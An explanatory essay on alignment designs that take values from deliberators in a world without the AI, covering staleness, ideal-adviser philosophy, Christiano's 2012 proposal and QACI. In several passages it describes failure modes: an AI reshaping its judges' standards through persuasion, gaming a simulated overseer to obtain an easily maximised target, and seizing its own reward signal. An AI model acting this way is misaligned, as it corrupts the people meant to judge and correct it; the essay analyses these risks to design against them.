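# Verdicts from a World Without the AI: When Counterfactual Deliberators Stop Being Relevant

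## Why ask people in a world without the AI, and what goes wrong

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, or what would be good for them. Indirect normativity is an approach to that problem in which designers describe a way of finding the values an AI should serve, instead of writing those values down. The method is usually a hypothetical deliberation, in which the AI should aim for whatever certain people would conclude if they had the time and knowledge to think the matter through. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, says that the designers "specify a way to specify what we value".

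Some proposals place this deliberation in a world the AI never affected. The *deliberators* are the people whose conclusion counts, whether they are real, simulated or merely predicted. Their conclusion is the *verdict*, which may be a ruling on one question, a set of principles or a function that scores whole outcomes. The *actual world* is the one in which the AI exists and acts. In the *AI-free world*, nobody ever switched the AI on, or it does nothing. The great advantage of deliberators in the AI-free world is that the AI cannot influence them. But they also don't know what is happening in the actual world, which causes most of the difficulties with these proposals.

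### Goals that are hard to write down

The AI in these proposals has a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of events a number, and it tries to make that number high. Philosophers more often speak of a utility function, which gives a number to each possible state of the world. The two terms overlap a good deal, but *reward* can also mean, more narrowly, a signal that a learning program receives. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets such programs aside, because a program that aims only for a high signal may take control of the signal and give itself the highest reward. A utility function rates the state of the world itself, so in principle the AI gains nothing by faking a reading, but someone still has to supply the function.

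Short descriptions of what people value go wrong quickly. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Longer descriptions also fail, though more slowly. Suppose human values were a sum of hundreds of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ..., and designers transferred the first ten into a machine without error. The machine would completely disregard the rest. Yudkowsky suggests it might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that, outside the laboratory, there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly enough that a more capable machine is sure to do good by pursuing them.

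Even a complete list would reflect the time in which it was written. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, describes ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks needed an instruction that allowed for the possibility that they were wrong.

A deliberation can play that part. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains the basic formula. For any possible world *w*,

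U(*w*) = how good a person would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then picks the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of U(*w*), given that it does *a*. Nobody has to carry out the reflection, because the AI estimates what its result would be. Christiano expects the AI to act sensibly when it is unsure of that result. The essay also describes a variant in which people judge actions instead of worlds. Actions are easier to judge than a whole world, which is so large and complicated that a person might have to think for a very long time, and become someone quite different, before being fit to judge it.

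Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, takes all living people as its deliberators. In its simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for B if he knew this, so Yudkowsky counts B as what Fred wants. The full proposal extends this much further, to what people would wish if they also thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had grown up longer together. The AI acts on those wishes to the extent that they agree. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to being turned into paperclips, as Arbital puts it, but people may never agree on pizza toppings.

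### What cutting the causal path achieves

This leaves open which world the judges live in. If we make the obvious choice and use the people who are already around, whom the AI could consult, the AI's actions change the judges as well as the world. Write *w*ₐ for the world that follows from action *a*, and *J*ₐ for the standard by which people would judge a world once the AI has done *a*. The AI is then trying to maximise *J*ₐ(*w*ₐ). It can do so by making *w*ₐ better or by changing *J*ₐ until people approve of whatever *w*ₐ happens to be, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns of a related incentive for AI agents to reshape people's preferences to make them more predictable.

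Current AI systems can change minds under the right conditions. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue and prepared in advance. Much of the advantage came from how quickly the systems supplied information. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

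Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less reason to worry about ordinary use. The experiment assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, to an unmodified chatbot, or to an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anybody into a conversation of that kind. This is reassuring about voters but less so about deliberators, because their job is to give the matter their full attention, which is much closer to the open conversation.

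If the deliberators instead live in a world without the AI, the AI maximises *J*₀(*w*ₐ), where *J*₀ is the standard that people hold in a history without it. The action *a* no longer appears in the standard, so the AI can't change the standard by flattering or frightening people in the actual world. It can raise its score only by changing the world. A *channel of influence* is any route by which the AI's choices can change the verdict, and using deliberators from a world without the AI closes every channel that runs through their own experience. (The AI's choices might still influence the verdict without a causal path if the deliberators reason about what the AI will do with their answer, but that is a separate worry.) In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave an early and exact specification of such a goal, but denied that it was an adequate solution to the problem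 of controlling AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same device for a system that only answers questions. A user asks how probable an event is if the system's output has no effect on the world, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This removes any incentive for the system to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The paper warns that if the hypothetical flatly contradicts the AI's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer can look valid. An AI whose training data contain many records of its own actions may have this problem when it estimates what people would have thought without it.

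A more basic objection is that removing the AI removes its good influence along with the bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a large body of research and conclude that people form preferences partly through the tools and institutions they use. An AI that people use will therefore shape them, whatever its designers intend. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern this influence, and to ask whether people endorse the result on reflection and whether it rests on good information. On this view, an AI that teaches somebody an important truth has influenced them, and deliberators in a world without the AI lose that truth as well as the manipulation.

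### How a verdict loses relevance

In *J*₀(*w*ₐ), people from one history judge the events of another. To see what can go wrong, suppose designers switch on an AI in year 0. By year 20 in the actual world, computers are running copies of human minds, which think, talk and remember the lives of the people they came from. The AI-free world has no such copies in year 20. The AI has to determine whether it may switch the copies off.

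The deliberators may never have considered the question. In a second example about Fred, Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. To answer, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines that his people lack and settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, which Yudkowsky estimates would take years of study. Fred's present wishes still offer some guidance. He would not want anyone to tile the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what either is. Similarly, people who had never thought about copied minds would object to killing a person, but they would have no settled view on whether stopping a copy kills anyone, or on whether it helps to save the copy's state first.

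People in the AI-free world may also have considered the question but relied on outdated facts. Their philosophers and novelists may well have discussed copied minds and concluded that a copy would feel nothing, because the best science they had pointed that way. Suppose that researchers in the actual world have since found strong evidence to the contrary. The verdict then rests on a factual mistake. In both cases, the verdict loses relevance because the people who gave it lacked facts, concepts or problems that the actual world now has. This loss of relevance is called *staleness*.

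New facts would not resolve every disagreement between two periods. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would recoil from marriage between black and white people. Learning more about life in 2000 might soften that reaction but is unlikely to remove it, because part of the difference lies in what those people valued.

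Values also change without anyone trying to change them, so the deliberators' values may drift as their history unfolds differently. Kanwal and Tran cite large international surveys that link differences in values between generations to economic security. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that the conditions of people's early lives shape their core values. Other evidence they cite shows that priorities shift with age and that choosing something can make a person value it more. Twenty years without the AI would mean different jobs, tools and childhoods, so the people of the AI-free world in year 20 would differ from their counterparts in more than what they have read. *Divergence* is this growing difference between the two worlds after they split.

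The history without the AI also isn't guaranteed to be the wiser one. Arbital rejects the idea of simply asking what civilisation would think a thousand years from now, for two reasons. The AI affects the answer, and if the AI did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. There may also be more than one such history. Yudkowsky expects that Fred, given the same start and the same crash course, would write different AIs in different branches of the future, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the resulting Freds. He calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*, and an AI that faces a lot of it has no single verdict to obey.

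### Snapshot, continued history and briefing

Designers have to decide when the counterfactual starts. The *snapshot* is the state of the deliberators and their surroundings at that moment. A snapshot from year 0 contains people this AI has not affected. By year 10, people know more about the problems of year 20, but the AI has had ten years to influence them.

They also have to decide whether history continues after the snapshot. If it does not, the deliberators can think for as long as they like, but their surroundings give them nothing new to consider. A model by Tomašev and colleagues illustrates the problem. At each step, an AI's estimate of a user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. If those values change at a steady rate, the estimate ends up lagging by 1/λ steps, or ten steps when λ is 0.1. If nobody updates the estimate, λ is zero and the gap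 grows for as long as people keep changing. Letting history continue in the AI-free world gives the deliberators new experience of that world, but the divergence grows as they gain it.

Finally, designers must decide what to tell the deliberators about the actual world. This information is called a *briefing*. It can range from a single sentence to a library, and designers can combine it with either of the other arrangements.

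With a fixed snapshot, the people of year 0 judge the question of the copied minds using the ideas of year 0. They might give a principle, such as a ban on killing anything that wants to go on living, and leave the AI to work out whether it covers copies. Nothing the AI does over the next twenty years can change their answer.

If the AI-free world's history continues, the AI consults the people living there in year 20. They have had two more decades of science and argument, and may have thought hard about minds in machines, or they may have banned brain scanning in year 12 and lost interest. The copies do not exist in that world, so they cannot speak for themselves. This could matter a great deal, since Arbital takes seriously the possibility that most of humanity would, even after reflection, accept a world in which people may create artificial people and hurt them.

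With a briefing, the deliberators learn that the copies exist, how they work and what they say about being switched off, so they can consider the question as the actual world faces it. But whoever writes the briefing can steer the verdict without lying, by choosing which truths to include. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. Keeping the AI away from the text removes only part of its influence. Over twenty years, its choices have helped determine which people were copied, what the copies are like and whether they plead to keep running, so even an honest account of the copies will expose the deliberators to the effects of those choices.

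## The ideal adviser: judging a situation that is not one's own

Moral philosophers have long studied how someone in one situation can judge what would be good in another. The same question arises when we ask people in a world without the AI about copied minds. Philosophers usually study it for a single person. People often want things that are bad for them because they lack some fact, so we can't define what is good for a person as whatever that person wants. Ideal adviser theories instead define it as what an adviser, a better informed and more rational version of the same person, would want on that person's behalf.

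Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, a condition travellers often cannot recognize from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make things worse, while clear fluids would quickly help, even with the homesickness. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, and who never errs in choosing means to ends. Lonnie-Plus can see what the milk would do, and also how unappealing Lonnie would find the clear fluids.

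Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if placed in Lonnie's actual condition and circumstances, not what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink. More generally, if A is the actual person and A+ the idealised one, A's good depends on what A+ would want A to seek. The two can have quite different needs. For example, A may badly need more information, while A+ already knows everything.

On this account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and the available drinks. Lonnie-Plus is well placed to recognise those facts, but his opinion doesn't make the fluids good for Lonnie. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth, but the chance is one fifth because of the physics, whatever the physicist thinks. Suppose a second traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie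 but happens to want clear fluids. Tad will drink them and perk up while Lonnie stays listless. We can explain the difference by how well each traveller's wants fit his interests.

### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

There are two ways to use an idealised self, and they can give opposite answers. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, which includes the 1995 essay "Internal Reasons", calls them the example model and the advice model. Under the example model, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would want to do in ideal circumstances. Under the advice model, they have reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances.

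Smith's case against the example model adapts a story from the philosopher Gary Watson, which Tubert (2016) tells in full in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. A squash player, furious after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash the opponent in the face with a racquet. A fully rational version of the player would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over to do the same, the player will lose control and hit the opponent. An adviser who knows about the anger would tell the player to leave the court and calm down.

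The adviser in this story gives good advice despite not being angry or needing to leave the court. So an adviser can judge a predicament without sharing it. The example model goes wrong because the ideal self solves its own problem of how a calm person should behave after losing, and the actual player then copies the solution.

### The conditional fallacy

This is one case of a more general mistake, which Robert Shope described in 1978 and named the conditional fallacy. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, begins with the form that many philosophical definitions share:

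X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G if X were in circumstances C.

We can define a feature by how a thing would turn out in certain conditions. For example, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. To apply such a definition, we imagine the thing in those conditions and ask how it would turn out. But putting it in those conditions may change the feature we wanted to know about. We then learn something true about the altered thing, but nothing about whether the original has the feature.

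Suikkanen illustrates this with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. The chameleon is green when it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it would blush red if people looked at it. The definition therefore counts it as red even while it is green. In the squash case, F is being a good thing for the player to do and C is being fully rational. The imagined change removes the anger, which was the only reason not to shake hands.

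Some philosophers have tried to repair the general form. David Lewis specifies times more carefully and holds fixed the underlying properties that cause the response, so that the chameleon would keep the skin it had before anyone looked. Crispin Wright applies the test only where circumstances C obtain. This avoids the false answer about the unobserved chameleon but gives no answer about it at all, even though that was the case we wanted to know about.

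The advice model is a more local repair. It separates the circumstances in which somebody makes a judgment from the circumstances the judgment is about. Making the adviser calm and rational changes only the first, so the player stays angry, and the adviser can take the anger into account. (This doesn't help with colours, as Suikkanen points out, because there are no fully rational chameleons to advise the ordinary ones.)

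The repair depends on what the adviser knows. An adviser who hears only that the player has lost a match would sensibly recommend shaking hands, the same answer that made the example model look so bad. A version of Lonnie-Plus who knew about the homesickness but not the dehydration might well recommend the milk. Asking about the actual situation achieves little if the adviser has to fill in the details from their own situation. The facts that matter also tend to be particular and unflattering, such as a bad temper, and a general description of the case could easily omit them.

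### What the adviser takes as given

An adviser who knows the actual person's psychology must still decide how much of it to accommodate. Accepting everything the player wants would mean accepting the wish to hit someone, but the adviser must accept some of it to have anything to work from. Smith allows that preferring wine to beer can give one person, but not another, a reason to visit a wine bar. However, Tubert notes that Smith offers no way to tell which aspects of a person's psychology count as part of the circumstances and which the adviser may correct.

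Tubert responds by dividing desires into those that rest on other desires and those that don't. Somebody might want to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If the belief is false, the adviser can ignore the desire to take the bus, because it depended on that belief. The desire to go to the beach may not rest on another desire, and if so the adviser has to treat it as part of the circumstances. The same method applies to Bernard Williams's example of somebody who wants to drink from a glass that they believe contains gin but that actually contains petrol. The adviser ignores the desire to drink from this glass and keeps the desire for a gin and tonic.

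Tubert's adviser also takes the person's abilities as given. On this view, A has reason to do something in circumstances C if a version of A that deliberates soundly would advise A to do it in C. These circumstances include A's abilities and those of A's desires that don't rest on other desires. We don't advise people to fly to work by flapping their arms, and Tubert thinks advising the furious player to shake hands politely is a similar mistake.

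I find this persuasive about the squash court, but the rule has an awkward consequence. It classifies desires by whether they depend on other desires, regardless of where they came from. If an advertiser produced a craving last week, and the craving rests on nothing else the person wants, the adviser has to accept it along with the lifelong love of the beach, though other desires may outweigh it. An adviser who adapts carefully to a person's present state will also adapt to whatever anyone has done to bring that state about.

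### Advice from a group

The advice model is harder to apply when the advisers are a group that has to agree on rules. Suikkanen examines Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a code forbidding it, were we all perfectly rational in deliberating with one another. Such people talk through their disagreements and never resolve them by force, and they all know this. A rule against coercion would therefore settle no conflict among them and would only make their code longer and harder to teach. Suikkanen concludes that they would probably leave it out. If so, the theory fails to condemn coercion in our world, where people do coerce each other.

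Southwood rejects the obvious remedy, which is to have the ideal group agree on how *we* should live, as incoherent because people can only make agreements about their own conduct. In a later version, the group makes a conditional decision, as someone might decide to buy a house if they ever win the lottery. The members agree on the code they would live by in our imperfect circumstances, and that code can forbid coercion.

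Southwood and Suikkanen both think this version fails too, because of a case about charity. Most affluent people in our world give little, so a code made for our world might require each donor to give a great deal, as Suikkanen expects, or very little, as Southwood expects. Neither amount is right for the ideal group, whose members would all give and could each contribute a moderate share. But this objection applies only if the same code must govern both worlds. If the group's code only has to govern ours, the charity case is not a problem for the conditional decision, provided that the members know how people here behave.

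### How learning changes the adviser

So far the remedy has been to tell the adviser more. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (*Ethics*, 1994), and Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (*Ethics*, 1995), argue that this creates another problem, because informing people changes them.

Railton saw part of the difficulty. In a footnote to *Moral Realism*, he concedes that giving people the knowledge they need to judge their interests may disturb their psychology and alter what we were trying to measure. Even asking people about their preferences can affect their answers. Railton thought this called for caution and a theory of how such disturbances work, but he didn't take it as a reason to doubt that people have interests.

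The disturbance is tiny for Lonnie, who needs only one medical fact, but it's much larger when the choice is between whole ways of life. Suppose Mara is deciding whether to enter a closed religious order or become a touring musician. She can read about both, but some of what matters about each life may be clear only to someone who has lived it, so a fully informed Mara would apparently need to live both. If she tours for thirty years first, she learns what the convent is like for a retired musician. If she spends decades in the convent first, she learns what touring is like for a former nun. The two sequences could easily leave her with different preferences, and neither shows her what the second life would have been like if she had not lived the first.

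We could have Mara forget each life before she begins the next. She would then have to recover both sets of memories at the end to compare them, and we would need to know how someone who remembers two lives weighs one against the other. Her conclusion may depend on how the memories came back. If so, "the fully informed Mara" would describe several possible advisers, who might disagree.

The objection about authority is more fundamental. Imagine that all this experience leaves the adviser bored by both music and prayer, and amused that anybody could care so much about either. Why should the young Mara take this person's advice? The adviser has a causal connection to her and knows a great deal, but so might a stranger. Railton's reason for listening is psychological. He thinks that if we learned we would want ourselves not to pursue something once we saw it clearly, most of us would feel that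 this was a reason against pursuing it. That is very plausible when seeing clearly means learning about dehydration, but much less so when it comes with a new character, because Mara can reasonably suspect that the change in character, and not the knowledge, explains the advice.

### Replies

Railton offers a partial answer to the problem of order. We often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing, and a large change in belief can consist of many small ones. If the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, we could extend our judgments about small changes all the way to A+. Railton also observes that people whose beliefs become more alike tend to become more alike in their desires, so specifying everything A+ believes might largely determine what A+ wants. Railton calls both assumptions big ifs, and the objection from order denies the first. The argument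 does support trusting advisers who have learned a few things, because order can make less difference in a short series of small changes.

A second reply uses Railton's point that the adviser only recognises what is good for a person and does not make it so. If full information distorts Mara's judgment, her adviser is unreliable, but there may still be a fact about which life suits her. This resembles a view that Strandberg described in 2024 as common in recent work, on which being rational consists in responding to reasons, so that the reasons come first. (Smith's approach instead explains reasons in terms of rationality.) But we would then need a way to tell when an adviser has become unreliable. With Lonnie and Tad, we can test advice about drinks by waiting to see who recovers. We can't test Mara's adviser this way, because she will live only one life, and it will shape the standards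 by which she judges how it went.

Smith's theory suggests a different answer to the worry about who the adviser is. Smith argues that fully rational people would all have to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, because otherwise those desires would be too arbitrary to justify anything. If so, it hardly matters whether the informed Mara is still Mara, since any other ideal adviser would say the same about her case. But Smith admits that rational people might not converge, and that there would then be no reasons of this kind at all, which is a serious drawback of this solution.

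Tubert's narrower adviser is probably the most useful reply, although Tubert developed it to answer different objections. Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that the advice model ties reasons to advice and leaves out motivation. Sobel argued in 2001 that, under the model, a consideration could count as a reason even if it could never move either the actual person or the ideal one to act. The squash player's reason to leave the court may be an example, since the angry player ignores it and the calm adviser has no use for it. Tubert replies that the adviser has to work with desires and abilities the player already has, so it must be possible for the player to leave the court for that reason in those same circumstances, even if the player in fact stays.

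This also gives Mara a better reason to listen, because the advice starts from things she already cares about. An adviser who reasons well from Mara's basic desires, using the facts relevant to her decision, doesn't have to live through every alternative. The reply works best when those facts are ordinary ones, such as whether the order allows visitors or how many musicians can pay their rent. It helps less if she needs to know how the convent would feel after ten years, because learning that might change the desires the adviser was supposed to hold fixed.

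### When a verdict from elsewhere applies

The debate gives no reason to dismiss a verdict just because the deliberators live in different circumstances. Their distance can even help, as the squash player's adviser judges well partly because the adviser is calm. But the verdict must be about the actual case, and the deliberators must know the features of that case that determine the answer. Otherwise they will solve the problem as it would arise in their own circumstances, and even excellent advice for those circumstances may not fit the actual case.

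How much an ideal adviser needs to know depends on the question. Lonnie's adviser needs a few facts and remains recognisably Lonnie. Mara's adviser may need so much experience that Mara no longer has good reason to accept the verdict. More information therefore makes a verdict more relevant up to a point, but after that it may weaken the reason to treat the verdict as that of the original people. No reply in this debate locates that point for choices between whole ways of life.

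A verdict can also go out of date. Railton ties what is good for a person at a given time to the facts at that time, so Lonnie-Plus's advice about milk holds only while Lonnie is dehydrated. Once the fluids have worked, someone has to tell Lonnie-Plus that Lonnie's condition has changed.

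## A past interval replayed with a new question: Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI

Lonnie-Plus needs news whenever Lonnie's condition changes. Two designs from alignment theory are meant to work without such news. Both take their snapshot before the AI starts to act and give the deliberators practically unlimited time to think, in the hope that what they produce will still make sense decades later. Paul Christiano published the first in April 2012. The second is Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), in which an AI has to work out what someone would have written on a certain past day if a file on their computer had contained a different text.

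### Christiano's person and computer

Christiano starts from detailed data about one real person, such as brain scans. *Superintelligence 21*, a later instalment of the reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, defines the simulated person as the simplest system that would match those data. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum exchange about what to call the proposal, Christiano describes the original idea as putting a human in a box and modelling what goes in and what comes out. Christiano isn't very worried about small errors in the model, because a faulty model soon makes bad predictions and is easy to rule out.

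The simulated person, H, can use a hypothetical computer, T, with unlimited computing power. Christiano announced the proposal in *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), and the discussion beneath it describes what H might do with T. H could build a pleasant place to live, make copies of H for company, and find other colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth. Eventually H returns a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

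The number can depend on what the AI does, so it can give more guidance than a single number seems to offer. H can use T to simulate the AI, watch it reason, and set the number accordingly. Christiano hoped this would let H control the AI in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. *Superintelligence 21* instead describes the output as a whole value function.

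Simulation is also H's only way to learn about the outside world after the scan, because nobody sends anything in. H can use T to simulate a vast number of possible histories, including many in which somebody switches on an AI like this one, but H cannot tell from the setup which history is the actual one.

Watching the AI is also risky. A participant in the discussion worried that the AI could choose its behaviour with H's simulation of it in mind, so that H returns something easy to maximise. The AI could do this without sending H a signal, because it would know that H is working out what it will do. Another participant replied that H's program should take no input and should not run the AI, at least until the people inside understand how to do so safely. H is then safest when it ignores the AI, but the AI's behaviour is a large part of what H would need to know about the actual world.

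The same discussion contains an early complaint about staleness. H is a model of a present-day brain, and a reader asked what would happen once humans had modified themselves. The answer was that H could simulate the kinds of minds people turn into. The reader objected that the AI would mostly reason about these simulations without running them, so its standard would become "increasingly obsolete". This objection confuses the verdict with the AI's estimate of it. The verdict includes whatever H would have learned from the simulations, whether or not anybody runs them. But an AI that can't work out much of H's reasoning will rely on what it knows about ordinary people, and its estimate may be out of date even if the verdict isn't.

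Christiano expected the AI to make sensible guesses. People can tell that H would condemn torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people can too, and a weaker one could rely on people's understanding of each other or ask them. One critic proposed a test in which the brain data is replaced with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly turn back into it, and the definition begins with a brute-force search for the original. The definition still picks out H, but the AI can't learn anything about H from it. The AI would need a usable model of human beings from somewhere else, and the critic doubted that an early AI would have one. This objection is much weaker now than in 2012, because some AI systems out-persuade professional canvassers and so evidently know a good deal about people.

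Other objections concerned H. If human values are partly selfish, H and H's companions might tell the AI to look after them instead of the people outside. Railton avoided this mistake by asking what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie. H would also have to organise a society of copies and keep everyone's values steady until the work was done, which one participant thought far too hard for one person. Christiano accepted that H's values might change. H would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and Christiano guessed that this alone would change H's views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

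*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) rejects the whole approach, arguing that Christiano had formalised only how to hand over the problem and left the extrapolation of values "completely unspecified". The essay recommends that researchers find out how humans make decisions, refine that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. A reader replied that researchers had a workable way to begin on the handover but did not yet have one for this alternative. Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a catastrophe. Christiano advised against running an AI with this goal, and later thought that newer designs had mostly superseded the box.

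### One day, many times over

Leake's design also relies on a simulated person, but it identifies that person by a moment in history. Leake calls the user Cindy. She understands the whole scheme, as she must for it to work. A program on her computer uses her webcam and other sources to generate a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and displays it on her screen. Cindy then has a fixed period, say a day, to write a response file, called the answer. A second program starts the AI only after she has sent the answer.

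The two files serve as coordinates, so what Cindy writes on the real day matters very little. A gigabyte of random data almost certainly occurs nowhere else in history, so it identifies one computer on one day, with Cindy sitting in front of it. The AI's goal refers to a different version of that day, in which the random data is replaced by the words "what should the utility function be?" and enough spaces to fill the gigabyte. Cindy would have sent back a piece of mathematics, and the AI has to maximise whatever utility function that mathematics yields.

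A day is far too short for this, so Leake allows Cindy to ask for more of them. Write QACI(*x*) for the answer Cindy would have sent if the file had contained the text *x*. Her answer can itself include this expression. The first simulated Cindy, who finds the opening question *x*₀ in the file, might jot down some early ideas, *x*₁, and return QACI(*x*₁). A second Cindy then opens the file on the same morning, finds those notes where the random data should be, improves them, and returns QACI(*x*₂). The chain ends when one of them returns an actual utility function *U*:

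QACI(*x*₀) = QACI(*x*₁) = QACI(*x*₂) = ... = *U*

Each equals sign stands for one of Cindy's days. She remembers nothing from the earlier ones, so all her progress has to fit in the notes. A gigabyte of notes holds about a billion characters and can include software that one Cindy writes for the next. A Cindy can also ask for several successors at once, for example by starting fifty chains with different prompts and one more to combine their results. Leake suggests extending the scheme with longer intervals, several users who can talk by video, and access to a computer that runs calculations that need a great deal of computing power.

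This arrangement deals with one of the problems that Mara's adviser raised. Christiano's H lives through the entire deliberation and may be unrecognisable by the end. Each Cindy is at most a day older than the real one was that morning, even if the chain contains a million days, so the one who gives the final answer is still recognisably Cindy. Her notes can still drift, and she may come to trust notes that she could never have written in a day.

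It also gives the AI-free world hardly any time to diverge from the real one, because that world lasts only until Cindy sends her answer. The drawback is that no Cindy sees the day after the snapshot.

### Replacing the file

Leake and Persson, who worked on QACI at an organisation called Orthogonal, set out the replacement in mathematics. Let ω be the complete state of the world at a moment when the random data *b* are on Cindy's computer. A program *f* separates the data from everything else, which they call τ, and a second program *g* puts a world back together:

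*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ)

*g*(*b*′, τ) = ω′

If *b*′ is the new question, then ω′ is the same world with *b*′ in place of the random data. That world then evolves under the laws of physics, and the AI looks for the answer in that world's future.

Random webcam data would almost never spell out an English sentence. If the AI supposed that Cindy's webcam had produced one, it might conclude that somebody had tampered with the machine, and then predict what Cindy would do about the tampering. With *f* and *g*, the AI doesn't have to explain where the sentence came from, because it takes the world as it was and replaces one file. Cindy will notice the change and know that she is in one of the hypothetical days, but she has prepared for that.

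Many pairs of programs could make the change, so Leake and Persson give more weight to simple and fast programs, and to those whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original. Where several states of the world contain the right data, they prefer the closest in time, to guard against anyone later planting the same data elsewhere. The answer must also carry a signature computed from its text and the question, which makes it hard to mistake an unrelated file for Cindy's reply.

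### What the AI can learn about Cindy and what Cindy can learn

Nothing the AI does can change what Cindy would have written, because her day was over before the AI started. The new question replaces the random data in the past, but everything else about that morning stays fixed, including Cindy's mood and opinions. Her standard is therefore a *J*₀, in the earlier notation. Leake makes one exception, for what the original proposal calls "weird acausal stuff", such as Cindy reasoning about what the AI will do with her answer.

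The AI may still learn anything it can about Cindy. In Leake's account, it scans her brain after the launch. It could also read her old messages or ask her what she would have said. This information improves the AI's estimate of the verdict but doesn't appear on the simulated Cindy's screen. Similarly, a dead politician's letters may change a historian's view of what the politician would have done, without the politician learning anything from the historian.

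It would therefore be pointless for the AI to manipulate the real Cindy. If it persuaded her in year 5 to adore paperclips and then scanned her brain, it would have spoiled its best evidence about the Cindy of year 0, whose opinion is the one that counts. *Superintelligence 21* makes the same point about an AI whose owner labels some actions "friendly". If the AI treats the word as a clue to something else that it cares about, tricking the owner into saying it only makes the clue less useful. A reader of that summary was unconvinced, because an AI trained on such labels might learn to care about getting them. QACI avoids this problem by making the very large assumption that the AI already has the right goal.

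Protection from influence also doesn't make the AI's estimate accurate. The real Cindy will age and change her mind, so the evidence about that day gets worse with time unless the AI collects it early.

### A function in place of a ruling

If Cindy returned a ruling on the problems of year 0, it would soon be useless. The main defense of a fixed snapshot is that she can instead return a function, which the AI then applies to facts she never learns. People do this on a small scale when they decide, for example, to buy a house if they win the lottery. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant doubted that anybody could make a self-contained map of the world in advance, and argued that observation had to be part of the solution.

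Leake and Persson treat Cindy's answer as a program that takes several inputs, including two collections of observations and a hypothesis about the universe. The program gives every action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1, written *F*(*o*, *a*), where *o* stands for the observations and *a* for the action. Cindy chooses *F* without seeing *o*.

In the simplest version, *o* contains only material from before the launch, so it doesn't help with year 20. Leake and Persson suggest that the observations could instead work like an index, with the AI fetching entries from the world as needed, perhaps over the internet. Their AI also takes only one action, so that action would have to start whatever process deals with the copied minds twenty years later.

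Cindy is better prepared for copied minds than most people in year 0, because she expects to be one. If the AI simulates her in enough detail, she is a copy with a day to live, and her function will probably cover copies. It may favour them more than the real Cindy would. To test the function on something its author never imagined, suppose that by year 20 the copies have learned to merge. A thousand copies of one person lead separate lives for a year, then combine into a single mind that remembers all of those lives. Some copies look forward to this, while others, as the date approaches, would rather not merge.

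The AI now has to score merging them. If *F* forbids ending a person's life, it might count 999 deaths, because a thousand running programs have become one, or none, because no memories are lost. The formula will give some answer, but Cindy never decided which of these she meant. She is like Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, who has wishes that bear on the question but lacks the ideas needed to apply them.

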